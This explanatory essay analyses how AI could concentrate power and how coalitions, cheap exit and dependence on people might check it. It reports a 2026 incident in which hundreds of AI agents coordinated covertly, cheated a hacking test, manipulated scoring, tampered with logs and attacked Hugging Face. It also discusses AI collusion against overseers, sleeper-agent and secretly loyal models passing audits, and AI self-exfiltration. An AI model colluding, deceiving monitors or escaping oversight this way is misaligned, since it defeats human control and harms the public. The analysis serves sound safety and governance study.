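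Some evidence suggests that dominance fades without open revolt. Cheng describes student project teams in which domineering members gained influence at first but lost most of their advantage by the fourth week. Respected members gained influence over the four months of the study. The students risked little by ignoring a domineering teammate. Cheng argues that people tolerate a coercive leader only while he can still hurt them and challenging him looks worse than obeying him. If an AI-equipped actor's power to punish kept growing, there would be no reason to expect its influence to fade.

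### The AI Leviathan, premise by premise

Hendrycks proposes to recreate the forager arrangement among AI systems. He argues that making each system safe is not enough, because agents with acceptable goals can still come into conflict, and agents that share a goal can still act in ways that together defeat it, as fishers do when each keeps fishing while the stock runs down. Without an institution above them, AI agents could end up in a free-for-all.

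He then argues that humans solved a similar problem with weapons and with Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy, because people who could not rule preferred being equals to being ruled. AI agents could likewise delegate some of their power to a group in exchange for protection and order.

Hendrycks argues that laws and incentives may stop people from creating a malicious AI system, but achieve little against one that already exists unless someone can enforce them. He therefore thinks the best protection against such a system is other AI systems acting together. He cites the philosopher Peter Railton's *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* for this point.

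Finally, he argues that people should build the means of cooperation early. AI systems with different goals would need reliable ways to show each other what they are doing. He compares this with the internet, which was designed without security in mind and is still not safe after decades of patches.

Hendrycks doubts parts of his own proposal. He worries that one system might become stronger than the rest combined, and that there may be no good way to disable AI systems if they have few weaknesses. A coalition would then have no counterpart to the arrow that can kill a Hadza bully in his sleep. Its members might also collude against the people they are supposed to protect.

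To prevent collusion, he wants the Leviathan to depend on humans. He compares this to reef-building corals and the algae inside them, which supply oxygen and food in return for shelter. But he admits people have little to offer advanced AI systems. Designers could make the systems need human wellbeing in order to work, but systems that escaped this requirement would be more efficient and would tend to spread. He sees this dependence as a temporary help at best. Even so, he thinks several AI systems with different goals would plausibly be less dangerous than a single powerful one.

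The proposal also leaves open who would bear the burden of enforcement. Hendrycks argues in most of his paper that competition will favour selfish and deceptive AI systems. Such systems might want protection from a dominant one and still leave the fighting to others. Gavrilets's model gives a partial answer. It shows how selfish members could gain by defending a victim, but only if acting together is effective and demands little of each member.

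The name "Leviathan" also poses a difficulty, because foragers have no standing authority. Their coalitions form against a particular offender and usually disperse afterwards, whereas Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, to which Hendrycks compares them, is a collective with a monopoly on legitimate violence. If AI systems handed over their power to a permanent body, that body could itself become the dominant party, and members who had given up the means to resist would have trouble restraining it.

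### Hierarchy and punishment among AI agents

Early experiments suggest that learning agents can form hierarchies on their own. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 populations of six agents by trial and error on the game of Chicken. In each round, two agents meet and each plays either hawk or dove. Two doves score 0 each. A hawk that meets a dove scores 5, and the dove loses 2. Two hawks lose 10 each. Every agent had its own neural network and could see only which opponent it was facing.

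The agents learned to play hawk against some opponents and dove against others, so that each pair had a stable winner. The 300 populations settled into 248 different hierarchies, and only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. Which agent became dominant seems to have been arbitrary. Rachum and colleagues also report that agents enforced the hierarchy on others and passed it on to new populations. The hierarchy depended on agents recognizing their opponents, which the researchers tested by making opponents harder to recognize.

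If the agents couldn't tell each other apart, the balanced strategy would be to play hawk in 5 rounds out of 13, which would give everyone an average payoff of −0.77. In a hierarchy without cycles, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Number of opponents the agent dominates | Average score per round |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.6 |
| 0 | −2.0 |

Five of the six agents do better than −0.77 because the hierarchy spares them most of the damaging fights. The bottom agent does worse, but it can't improve its position alone. If it plays hawk against an opponent that expects it to yield, it loses 10 instead of 2. This is the first-mover problem again, and the game has no move that lets several low-ranking agents act together against a higher-ranking one. The experiment therefore shows that hierarchy can emerge where coalitions are impossible, but leaves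 open whether AI agents would level if they could form them.

Language models start from a very different position because they have learned from human writing about fairness, revenge and cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested them in a repeated game in which agents choose how much to contribute to a common pot. The agents could also choose an institution in which members pay to punish those who contribute little. Some models reached and sustained high cooperation. In others, cooperation fluctuated or declined over time, and some stuck to a fixed strategy whatever happened. Models trained to reason at length before acting, such as OpenAI's o1 series, cooperated much less than some older kinds of model.

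If better reasoning helps an agent notice when it can leave the work to others, that would work against the Leviathan. But o1 was an old model by 2026, and one game can't show how its successors behave. Punishing a stingy equal is also much easier than confronting an agent that could retaliate with far greater force.

### Seven hundred agents on the same side

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much larger case of cooperation among AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI's premises into what the company's agents had done. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

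According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents ran in isolated environments during the week under study but communicated through an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the hacking test they were taking. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their apparent motive was to learn how the scoring system worked.

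So AI agents can already organize themselves in numbers far beyond any forager band, without anyone telling them to. This removes one doubt about the AI Leviathan, namely whether AI systems could coordinate at all. But the agents coordinated to get around a restraint that people had placed on them, which is much closer to the collusion Hendrycks fears than to leveling.

About 500 agents did not take part in the attack, and at least one recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Refusing to join a bully is useful, but it is still second-order free riding if nobody confronts him or warns anyone. The figures also don't show how many of the 500 deliberately stayed out, since some may have had other work to do.

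The incident exposes a trade-off in Hendrycks's plan. To restrain each other, AI systems need a channel for exchanging warnings and agreeing on a response, but agents that want to deceive people could use the same channel. Keeping agents apart prevents collusion, but it also prevents leveling. A channel that people can read in full could help, but only if its records are trustworthy, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fakes.

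### Whether copies count as separate members

A hundred copies of one AI model can do a hundred times the work for a coalition, and may count as a hundred in a contest of force, but they don't supply a hundred independent judgements. An argument that persuades one copy to side with a would-be dominant will probably persuade most of them, and a loyalty that someone hid in the model during training would be in all of them. If the would-be dominant is another copy of the same model, the others may share its aims from the start.

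Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which repeated measurements tend to err in the same direction. It gives the number of fully independent measurements that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of measurements and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Suppose the same formula holds for AI systems judging whether one of them is seeking power. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred copies of one system count as only about two independent judges, and adding more copies never raises the number above two. Ten different systems with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 3.6. These correlations are invented, but they show why ten varied members may be better than a hundred similar ones.

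Using systems from several developers should therefore help, though perhaps less than you might expect from the number of developers. Companies train their models on much of the same text, use similar methods and sometimes train one model on another's outputs, so an attack or a misleading argument that works on one model may work on several. But hiding the same loyalty in models from five companies would be harder than hiding it in a model from one.

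Developers' different interests affect whether their systems can act together, as well as how well those systems judge. If an AI system obeys its developer, it can join a coalition only when the developer allows it. An AI Leviathan made of obedient systems would therefore be an alliance of companies, with all the companies' reasons to hold back. Systems that did not obey their developers could restrain a company that was seeking power, but they would also be harder for people to control.

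### Slowing down together

In 2026, the leading AI companies began to publicly discuss slowing down together. Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman agreed with the general aim, and Elon Musk expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

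A company that lets in evaluators accepts a limit on itself. Coordination on pace could go beyond such self-restraint, but it faces the same problem as a forager camp. Every company might be safer if all of them slowed down, but any one of them would gain by carrying on while the others slowed. The companies could borrow the forager solution and promise to slow down only as long as all the others do. Each company's cooperation would then be decisive, but any company that thought a slowdown unnecessary could veto it.

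Whether a slowdown reduces the leader's power depends on who slows down. In the earlier example, the leader is four months ahead of its nearest follower and twice as capable. If everyone halves their speed, the follower needs eight months to make up the distance, and the leader stays twice as capable. If only the leader stops for four months, the follower catches up. A limit that applies only above a certain level of capability would therefore narrow the gap, while an equal slowdown would protect whoever was ahead. An equal slowdown could also leave out the public, since a few companies can restrain each other and still dominate everyone else.

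Later in September, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and the companies that signed it are among the most powerful in the industry. Its main provisions rely on each company to police itself, as a forager camp would if it relied on its best hunters to keep a promise to be modest.

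Government oversight might eventually give the accord some force, but that force would come from a state rather than from weaker parties acting together. A state that controls AI systems could also be the party that most needs restraining. The accord would be closer to a leveling coalition if smaller companies, customers and other governments took part and agreed in advance what each would do to a company that broke its promises.

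## Cheap exit from a dominant party

People in a camp can each walk away from a bully without anyone else's agreement, so the camp can empty around him without a fight or any organizing. Companies that want to punish a peer together, however, must first agree on how to do it.

### Why a forager can walk away

Thomson and colleagues explain why membership of a forager camp is voluntary by quoting James Woodburn's observation that moving to another camp "involves no loss of property and no sacrifice of any important interests". People own little more than they can carry, and each adult has the skills to make a living anywhere in the territory. Newcomers can also get food. Among the !Kung, a core group nominally owns each water hole and the food around it, but in practice visitors may use both, and hunters share large game with residents and visitors.

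George Silberbauer, who studied San people in Botswana, concluded that "voluntary membership means that subjection to band policies is also voluntary." If people can leave easily, a decision binds them only while they would rather stay. Some foragers also avoided ties that would make leaving harder. The Hadza avoided depending economically on outsiders, and the Mbuti preferred to pass on goods in ways other than trade, because trade could create dependence.

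Palomar College's *Bands and Tribes* notes that leaders in forager bands can't stop families from leaving. Richard Lee observed that Ju/'hoansi communities often split before they reached the number of people the land could feed, so quarrels rather than hunger drove them apart. This shows that people moved for social reasons, but not how many were escaping a bully, since quarrels between equals also split camps. The possibility of exit may still restrain a would-be chief when nobody leaves, because he knows that people could.

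Easy exit also has a drawback, because a bully whom one camp drives out can join another as easily as his victims could have, unless its members already know his reputation.

### What a dominant must leave the others

Biologists have turned this kind of restraint into a bargaining problem. Vehrencamp (1983), in *A model for the evolution of despotic versus egalitarian societies*, assumed that a dominant animal can bias the division of food or offspring in its own favour only up to the limit set by what its subordinates could get outside the group. In the simplest case,

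least the dominant must leave a subordinate = value of life elsewhere − cost of moving

A subordinate's outside option is the value of life elsewhere minus the loss from moving. If life elsewhere is worth 10 and the loss from moving is 1, the dominant party must let the subordinate keep 9 or it will leave. If the loss is 7, letting it keep 3 is enough, so the dominant party can take 6 more without being any stronger. A ruler therefore has a reason to spend money on making departure harder, for instance by posting guards or keeping subordinates in debt.

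Summers's *The evolutionary ecology of despotism* lists the assumptions behind the original model: there is one dominant, it loses nothing by dominating, and a subordinate can escape only by leaving to breed alone. A subordinate that leaves faces both the journey and competition for places to breed. Foragers are better off than these animals because followers make life unpleasant for anyone who tries to dominate them, and people who leave can join another camp instead of living alone.

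Summers also describes a later version of the theory, in which the dominant may have to make two kinds of concession. A "staying incentive" keeps a subordinate from leaving, and a "peace incentive" keeps it from fighting for the top position. The staying incentive shrinks as living independently gets harder, while the peace incentive grows with the subordinate's chance of winning a lethal fight. So either a poisoned arrow or somewhere else to go is enough, alone, to give a man some protection.

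Both incentives also get smaller as the group becomes more productive. Suppose a dominant and a subordinate together produce 20, and the subordinate's outside option is 9. The subordinate must get 45% of the total to stay. If they produce 40 and the outside option is still 9, the subordinate needs only 23%. The option to leave therefore guarantees the subordinate a minimum, which may be less than a fair share. If AI greatly increased what a supplier and its customer could produce together, the supplier could keep the whole increase unless the customer's alternatives also improved.

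How well someone would do in another camp depends on who is in charge there. If every other camp had a bully who left newcomers with only 3, someone who lost 1 by moving would end up with 2.

### How exit closes

In 1970, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that early states formed where people could not easily move away. He mainly compared Peru with the Amazon basin. Farmers in Peru's narrow valleys had little good land to flee to, so leaders could make them pay tribute. In the Amazon, good land was plentiful, so people could leave, and states formed less readily. Summers stresses the role of war and conquest in this theory, because geographical barriers matter most to people who have just lost a war.

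Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, asked why foragers, who had coalitions and weapons, would have let a leader become a despot. They argue that leaders were useful before they were oppressive, and that followers then found it too hard to leave.

Their simulation has 50 patches of land. Some people on each patch want a leader and some don't, and one of those who do becomes leader at random. Each group tries to produce a surplus, for example by building an irrigation system. Its chance of success falls as it grows, because large groups are harder to coordinate:

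chance of a surplus = e^(−g × n)

Here n is the group size, and g measures how fast coordination breaks down as the group grows. With a leader, g is 0.01. Without one, it is 0.1 in the runs where leaders help a lot. By this formula, a group of 20 produces a surplus 82% of the time with a leader and 14% without one.

The leader keeps part of the surplus, which lets him have more children, and the rest lets the group grow. Followers' children inherit a limit on how much they will let a leader keep, and they leave if he exceeds it. Some die on the way, and the chance of dying represents how hard it is to move. Survivors join another patch at random.

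When followers could move without risk, they evolved to tolerate very little greed, and leaders shared most of the surplus to keep them. When a fifth of those who moved died, followers who tolerated greedier leaders did better than those who readily left, and leaders evolved to keep a large part of the surplus. Powers and Lehmann call this tolerance voluntary, but only in the sense that leaving would have been worse.

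A penalty for moving did not produce rulers by itself; leaders also had to improve coordination. In runs where they barely did so (without a leader, g was 0.02, which gives a group of 20 a 67% chance of a surplus), leadership never took hold, whether or not moving carried a penalty.

Population growth then removed another way out. In one run of the model, groups grew from about 40 people to about 80 as leadership spread. People without leaders competed with these larger groups for the same land and lost. When the surplus allowed only a little growth, leadership could still appear, but it collapsed as leaderless groups came back. Hunter-gatherers usually lived at fewer than 0.1 people per square mile, and early irrigation farmers at 6 to 25, so a farmer who wanted to start again elsewhere would probably have found the land occupied.

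Live Science's *How Despots Arose With Agriculture* distinguishes needing a leader from being unable to change leaders. Despotism isn't inevitable when people need a leader but can switch to another. It becomes likely when they have also put years of work into a plot of land or an irrigation system that they can't take with them. Farmers in ancient Egypt also had desert on either side. "There was basically nowhere else to go," Powers told Live Science in *Origins of Hierarchy*.

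The historical cases fit the model, but there are only a few, and the researchers already knew about them. Irrigated valleys also had stored grain and armies, which could have produced despots even if leaving had been easier. The simulated followers can leave but can't join forces. Instead, the model represents coalitions as a lower cap on how much a leader can gain from the surplus. With a lower cap, leaders keep less however hard it is to leave, so a society with strong coalitions could tolerate somewhat harder exit.

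### Customers who change supplier

Vehrencamp wrote about animals, and Powers and Lehmann wrote about early farmers, so applying their reasoning to AI companies is an inference. Their distinction between being unable to do without a leader and being unable to leave a particular one carries over well. A firm whose competitors all use AI may be unable to give it up, just as leaderless groups could not survive among larger ones. The firm can still avoid exploitation if it can easily change supplier.

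At present, a customer can usually switch to another AI provider, since no company has a clear lead and open-weight models trail by only a few months. If open-weight models were the only alternative, the most the leader could charge would depend heavily on that lag. Suppose the leading model is worth 20 to a customer, a model's worth is proportional to its capability, and switching costs 1. With a four-month lag and a four-month doubling time, a free open model is worth 10. The customer could get 9 by switching, so the leader can charge at most 11. If capability doubles every month, the same lag makes the open model worth only 1.25, and the leader can charge up to 19.75, which leaves the customer with almost no protection.

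A second leading company protects customers better. If its model is worth 19 and it charges 3, a customer who pays 1 to switch keeps 15, so the first company can't charge more than 5 without losing that customer. That protection disappears if the two companies agree on prices or one of them falls well behind.

Switching models is harder for customers who have built one more deeply into their work. Someone who uses a model to summarize documents can try another the same afternoon. A bank whose agents handle payments would have to test the replacement thoroughly, because instructions written for one model may work badly on another. Customers can also adapt a closed model with extra training on their own data, but they usually can't take the adapted model with them when they leave. This puts them in much the same position as the farmer with his canal, since a supplier can take more from them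 before they leave if they have invested more.

The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw copies that customers have already downloaded. A customer that rents computers to run its copy can switch providers and keep the same model. But the developer may stop publishing new versions, so the customer's outside option can get worse over time even if nobody takes the model away.

### Suppliers who expel customers

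Suppliers can end the relationship too. In August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to cut off Cursor, a maker of programming software, from its models after SpaceX bought the company. Anthropic had similarly restricted Windsurf, another maker of programming tools, in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice before it lost most of its direct access to Anthropic's models. The sale to OpenAI fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

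A company has an ordinary commercial reason not to supply a rival, and neither decision was an attempt to rule anyone. But both show that access can depend on who owns a customer, not just on whether it pays. An expelled customer has the same outside option as one that leaves by choice, but may have to move in a hurry. If alternatives are worth 10 and moving costs 7, expulsion leaves it with 3, and it will put up with a lot to avoid that. Such a customer might not join a coalition against its supplier, or even criticize it openly.

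Members of forager camps also band together to drive out an overbearing person. The AI counterpart would be a group of suppliers and customers that refused to deal with a company seeking power. Whether that would hurt the company depends on how much it needs them.

### Staff who leave

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used the threat of exit against its board. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, most of the staff signed a letter saying that they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Within days, Altman had returned and three of the four directors who had removed him had left the board.

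The bargaining limit explains much of this. Microsoft's offer gave hundreds of people a good alternative at once and made it easy to move. The board had the legal power to choose a chief executive, but the company was about to lose nearly all its staff. Expelling Altman also failed as a sanction because he could take his followers with him, whereas a forager camp that drives out a bully usually expects him to leave alone.

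But the staff used their power to restore a leader, and in doing so defeated the only body that could dismiss him. They were arguably resisting domination by the board, and some may have seen it that way. In either case, easy exit strengthens whoever the potential leavers support, and it levels power only if they want power to be less concentrated.

Individual resignations are a weaker check. A researcher who quits in protest can warn the public, but the company can hire a replacement. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that easy departure can weaken protest from within, because the people who care most about an organization's decline are often the first to leave. If worried employees leave an AI company one after another, those who remain will probably object less.

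### Leaving without getting out of reach

A Hadza man who walks two days away from a bully stops dealing with him and gets out of range of his arrows. Leaving an AI provider ends the dealings but doesn't protect against attacks that use its models. Hugging Face could not have prevented the July attack by cancelling an OpenAI subscription, and an attacker could use GLM-5.3 to find a way into the browser of someone who has never used the model.

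The same goes for surveillance and market power. People who refuse to use an AI system may still walk past the cameras it monitors. A small firm that stops buying from a dominant AI company may still have to compete with that company's products. Residents who want to get away from an AI-equipped state have to emigrate, which is expensive and possible only if their government lets them leave and another country admits them.

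The invented figures below illustrate how much this exposure changes the bargaining limit. Each case starts with a life elsewhere worth 10.

| Case | Harm that follows the leaver | Cost of moving | Outside option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager who joins another camp | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Farmer tied to an irrigation system | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| AI customer who switches but stays exposed | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| The same customer with free switching | 6 | 0 | 4 |

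The exposed customer can leave as easily as the forager but is no better off than the farmer, because a dominant party that can hurt people at a distance doesn't need to lock them in. Removing the cost of switching gains the customer only 1.

An AI system that seeks power on its own would be harder still to leave. While its developer controls it, people can stop giving it work or shut it down. If it has escaped and is running on other people's machines, they have no contract to cancel. Within Hendrycks's proposed Leviathan, an AI system that could copy itself out of a dominant system's reach would be hard to dominate, but it could escape its human overseers in the same way. Developers have good reason to prevent such escapes, but doing so removes the kind of exit that foragers have.

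### Can policy keep exit cheap?

Interoperability, portable data and domestic computing capacity could each preserve some ability to leave a dominant party. Interoperability lets customers replace one supplier's product with another's without much rebuilding. Several AI companies accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so a programmer can sometimes try a different model by changing a few lines of code. The rapid turnover at the top of Epoch's index shows that customers have had good alternatives, but it doesn't show how many customers switched.

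Data portability laws make switching even easier. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers transfer their data to a rival and phases out the fees for doing so. It helps more with moving files and records than with changing a workforce's habits or adapting agents tuned to one model.

Easy switching also helps the leader attract customers. If one company's model is clearly better, customers who can change supplier in an afternoon may all choose it, and the company could grow very powerful while charging modest prices and treating every customer well. Similarly, in Powers and Lehmann's simulation, free movement made leaders generous but did not eliminate them, and their groups became larger than those of greedier leaders.

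For states, domestic computing capacity matters more, because a foreign supplier might cut them off during a dispute. China has gone furthest in building an alternative to American AI, and its short lag is encouraging evidence that a country can leave and remain fairly capable. But China has a very large economy and many AI engineers, and it still relies on American chips. A smaller state could run open-weight models in its own data centres to protect its hospitals and tax offices from a sudden cut-off. It would still buy its chips from abroad, and the data centres would help keep a foreign power's agents out of its networks only if the state also used the centres for defence.

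## Whether the dominant party needs the others

Refusing to deal with a powerful party restrains it only if it needs something from the people who refuse. A forager bully has no guards or servants, so he relies on the people he wants to rule for food, protection, and care when he is ill. His dependence is how much he loses when they stop cooperating.

Sharing meat insures a hunter against bad luck. Suppose, for illustration, that a man kills a large animal on one day in ten. If he hunted and ate alone, he would go ten days without a kill about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Five equally good hunters would all fail for ten days only 0.5% of the time, so a camp where they share nearly always has some meat. Even a man twice as good as the others would face an 11% chance of ten days without a kill if he hunted alone. The camp can take this insurance away without fighting him, by refusing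 to share with him.

### What followers can demand

A ruler with soldiers and tax collectors has less to fear from any one villager, but he now depends on them to carry out his orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, and members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed within three days. Taxpayers can also weaken a ruler, though more slowly, because a ruler who relies on taxes loses revenue when they stop working or hide their income.

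A refusal hurts the ruler less if he can easily find someone else to do the work, so followers can demand no more than it would cost to replace them. Suppose an official's work is worth 150 a year to a ruler, and replacing him would cost 100, including a successor's pay and training. The official can demand up to 100 in pay or better treatment. If an AI system could take over for 5, the most he can demand falls to 5, even though he works as well as ever. He might do better to leave, but his prospects elsewhere also get worse if other employers can use the same system.

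How hard followers are to replace also affects whether they can block an order they object to. Suppose an illegal order is worth 60 to the ruler, and he must replace everyone who refuses to carry it out.

| Cost of replacing each follower | Most that each can demand | Refusals that make the order a net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 |

One conscientious official is enough when replacement costs 100, but 13 are needed when it costs 5, and each may hope that the others will take the risk. Mass refusals would also be somewhat less effective, because a ruler could start a thousand copies of an AI system as soon as he had the hardware, while he cannot train a thousand new soldiers in a week.

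### Seizing power without helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize control of a country. Coup plotters have always needed many helpers, who might refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with just a few battalions, but even then the plotters needed those battalions to take part and the rest of the army to stay out. Coups are very rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI systems could do the helpers' work if they surpassed top human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design and could also control fighting robots.

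The plotters would then need to control the AI systems instead. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways to do this. The most overt is to build systems that obey one leader. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI follow his orders. In a war scare, the army might deploy these systems before anyone had decided what they should do if his orders were illegal.

Secret loyalties would be harder to spot. A chief executive whose AI systems do most of the company's research could tell them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation could build the same loyalty into its successors, some of which could eventually run the army's drones. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide a goal until they can act on it. As of 2025, though, such deception was crude and easy to discover, and inserting it took a lot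 of technical work that colleagues would probably notice.

The third way is access to capabilities that others lack. Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could take over the state's military systems. Someone with automated research and factories could build a private army in secret, which is nearly impossible today because the work takes many people a long time.

All three ways depend on AI far more capable than anything that existed when they wrote, and the first two also require governments or armies to have deployed it widely. Armies test what they buy, but Davidson and his co-authors argue that a company's internal systems might already be disloyal by then and could put great effort into passing the tests. Auditors with weaker AI might not catch them. Davidson and his co-authors concede that detection methods will improve too, so it is unclear which side would win.

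A second objection is that rival developers could check each other's systems. This is reassuring while no company has a clear lead, as in late 2026. That check would fail if one developer outgrew the rest, or if a government merged the leading companies into a single project.

People may also hesitate to use AI in a power grab if they fear it will turn on them, as Hadshar points out in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. The attack on Hugging Face gives them reason for that fear, since OpenAI's agents carried it out without anyone at the company asking them to. A dictator who replaced his guards with agents like these would be taking a considerable risk. But people who attempt coups often take such risks, and developers are working hard to make their systems more obedient.

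### Making leaders need people again

Most of the safeguards Forethought proposes would make a would-be ruler depend on other people again. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through human officers, each in charge of a few machines, or large operations could need approval from several officials, and a court could veto them. Armies should buy AI from several developers. Those developers should not all rely on the same company's AI to design their products, because that company could then subvert all of them.

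Inside AI companies, different teams should control different stages of development, and several people should review all the code. Auditors need access to training data and to a model's inner workings, since tests may not reveal a secret loyalty. Security has to withstand the company's own executives, who have the most authority to get around it. A company could record a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places, so anyone could later check whether somebody had altered the model.

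Other proposals would spread capabilities and information. AI that is good at political strategy should go to legislators of all major parties as well as to the government. The most dangerous hacking tools should go first to people defending critical systems, and several groups should watch how those people use them.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors reply that a government can't rewrite an AI company's terms of service on its own, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. The second point is plausible, but it is a guess about motives. The safeguards look weakest against a popular head of state who already controls the army and is willing to break rules. A safeguard against one group can also help another. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for company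 executives to stage a coup but easier for officials.

### Losing the reason to serve people

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that a ruler who never plans a coup may still treat people worse once he stops needing their work. They think states and companies look after people because their work brings in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A state that builds schools gets more productive taxpayers, and a technology company that offers generous perks keeps engineers it can't easily replace. If AI did the work more cheaply, the first reason would disappear. Governments could fund themselves with taxes from AI companies, companies could trade with each other, and neither would earn anything by educating or employing ordinary people.

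Drago and Laine compare this with rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from their citizens' work. By their figures, oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. They suggest that a rise in the company-tax share towards oil-state levels would be a sign that the curse was beginning.

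Oil states have turned out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each country one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway, by contrast, was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen.

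Rulers can serve people whose work they don't need, but only if votes or fear of revolt make them. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would last. AI could help a regime find rebels early, cheap drones could help defeat them, and a ruler who gave in could later break his promises. They put more hope in strong democratic institutions and in keeping human work at the centre of the economy. AI also removes two limits on the resource curse. Oil states have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, and they still need people to staff their ministries and armies.

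Some people object that customers will always want human teachers, nurses or waiters. Drago and Laine answer that parents may want human teachers and still be unable to pay for them if they have no wages and the state gains nothing from schools. But here they assume that voters have already lost their influence. In a working democracy, parents could vote to fund schools by taxing AI companies. Drago and Laine think competition would discourage this, because a country that spent heavily on its people might fall behind one that spent the money on AI. Norway has spent its oil wealth on its people for decades, though not during a race for military or technological supremacy.

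### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tried to take it from them. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve human wants fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because an economy needs workers and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse.

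If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken. AI systems would also be better than people at pursuing rewards that already encourage harm. The damage would then spread between institutions. For example, a company that no longer needs workers could use its profits to change labour law. Each step might look like sensible cost-cutting to whoever took it, but Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable to secure what they need to live.

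Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account every change makes the next one worse and nobody effectively fights back. People have often fought over new technologies. The mere expectation that AI will make workers unnecessary could set off strikes, political movements and new laws before AI is good enough to replace them. Jedlička calls such a sudden social change a "social singularity". He uses historical examples to illustrate recurring patterns, not to predict that resistance to AI would succeed.

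Timing matters in this dispute because workers who strike when replacing each of them costs 100 can win far more than workers who wait until it costs 5. If Jedlička is right that people react to what they expect, they may act while they still have leverage. If each step looks harmless, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, people may organize only after most of their leverage has gone.

Hadshar has since described a case in which powerful people seek advantage but never need a coup. In her 80,000 Hours scenario, AI companies provide most US federal tax revenue by 2032, and a council of officials and company executives controls AI development. The president wants to block a merger between two AI companies, but drops the plan after the council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause a collapse. The models run on the larger company's technology and are subtly biased in its favour. In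 an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar said elections could continue throughout. Parties would choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems, the candidates would compete to offer the best state handouts, and a few people would settle foreign policy and investment among themselves.

Nearly everyone would lose from this, including most people who are powerful now, but they might still fail to stop it. Hadshar told Qureshi that things might change too fast for courts and legislatures to keep up, and that people might mistake a permanent shift in power for ordinary corruption. Wars or unemployment could distract them, and some of today's elites might grow rich enough not to mind. These elites resemble the second-ranking male in Pandit and van Schaik's model, who benefits too much from the hierarchy to join a coalition against it. Hadshar also accepts that power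 may stay widely distributed, especially if automating AI research produces only modest gains and those behind can catch up.

### How far AI has replaced workers

AI companies are a good place to look for early signs of replacement because they have the best models and know how to use them. However, they report their own figures and have commercial reasons to make their products look capable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which an AI system must rerun the work behind a published paper and confirm its results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they were close to the maximum score.

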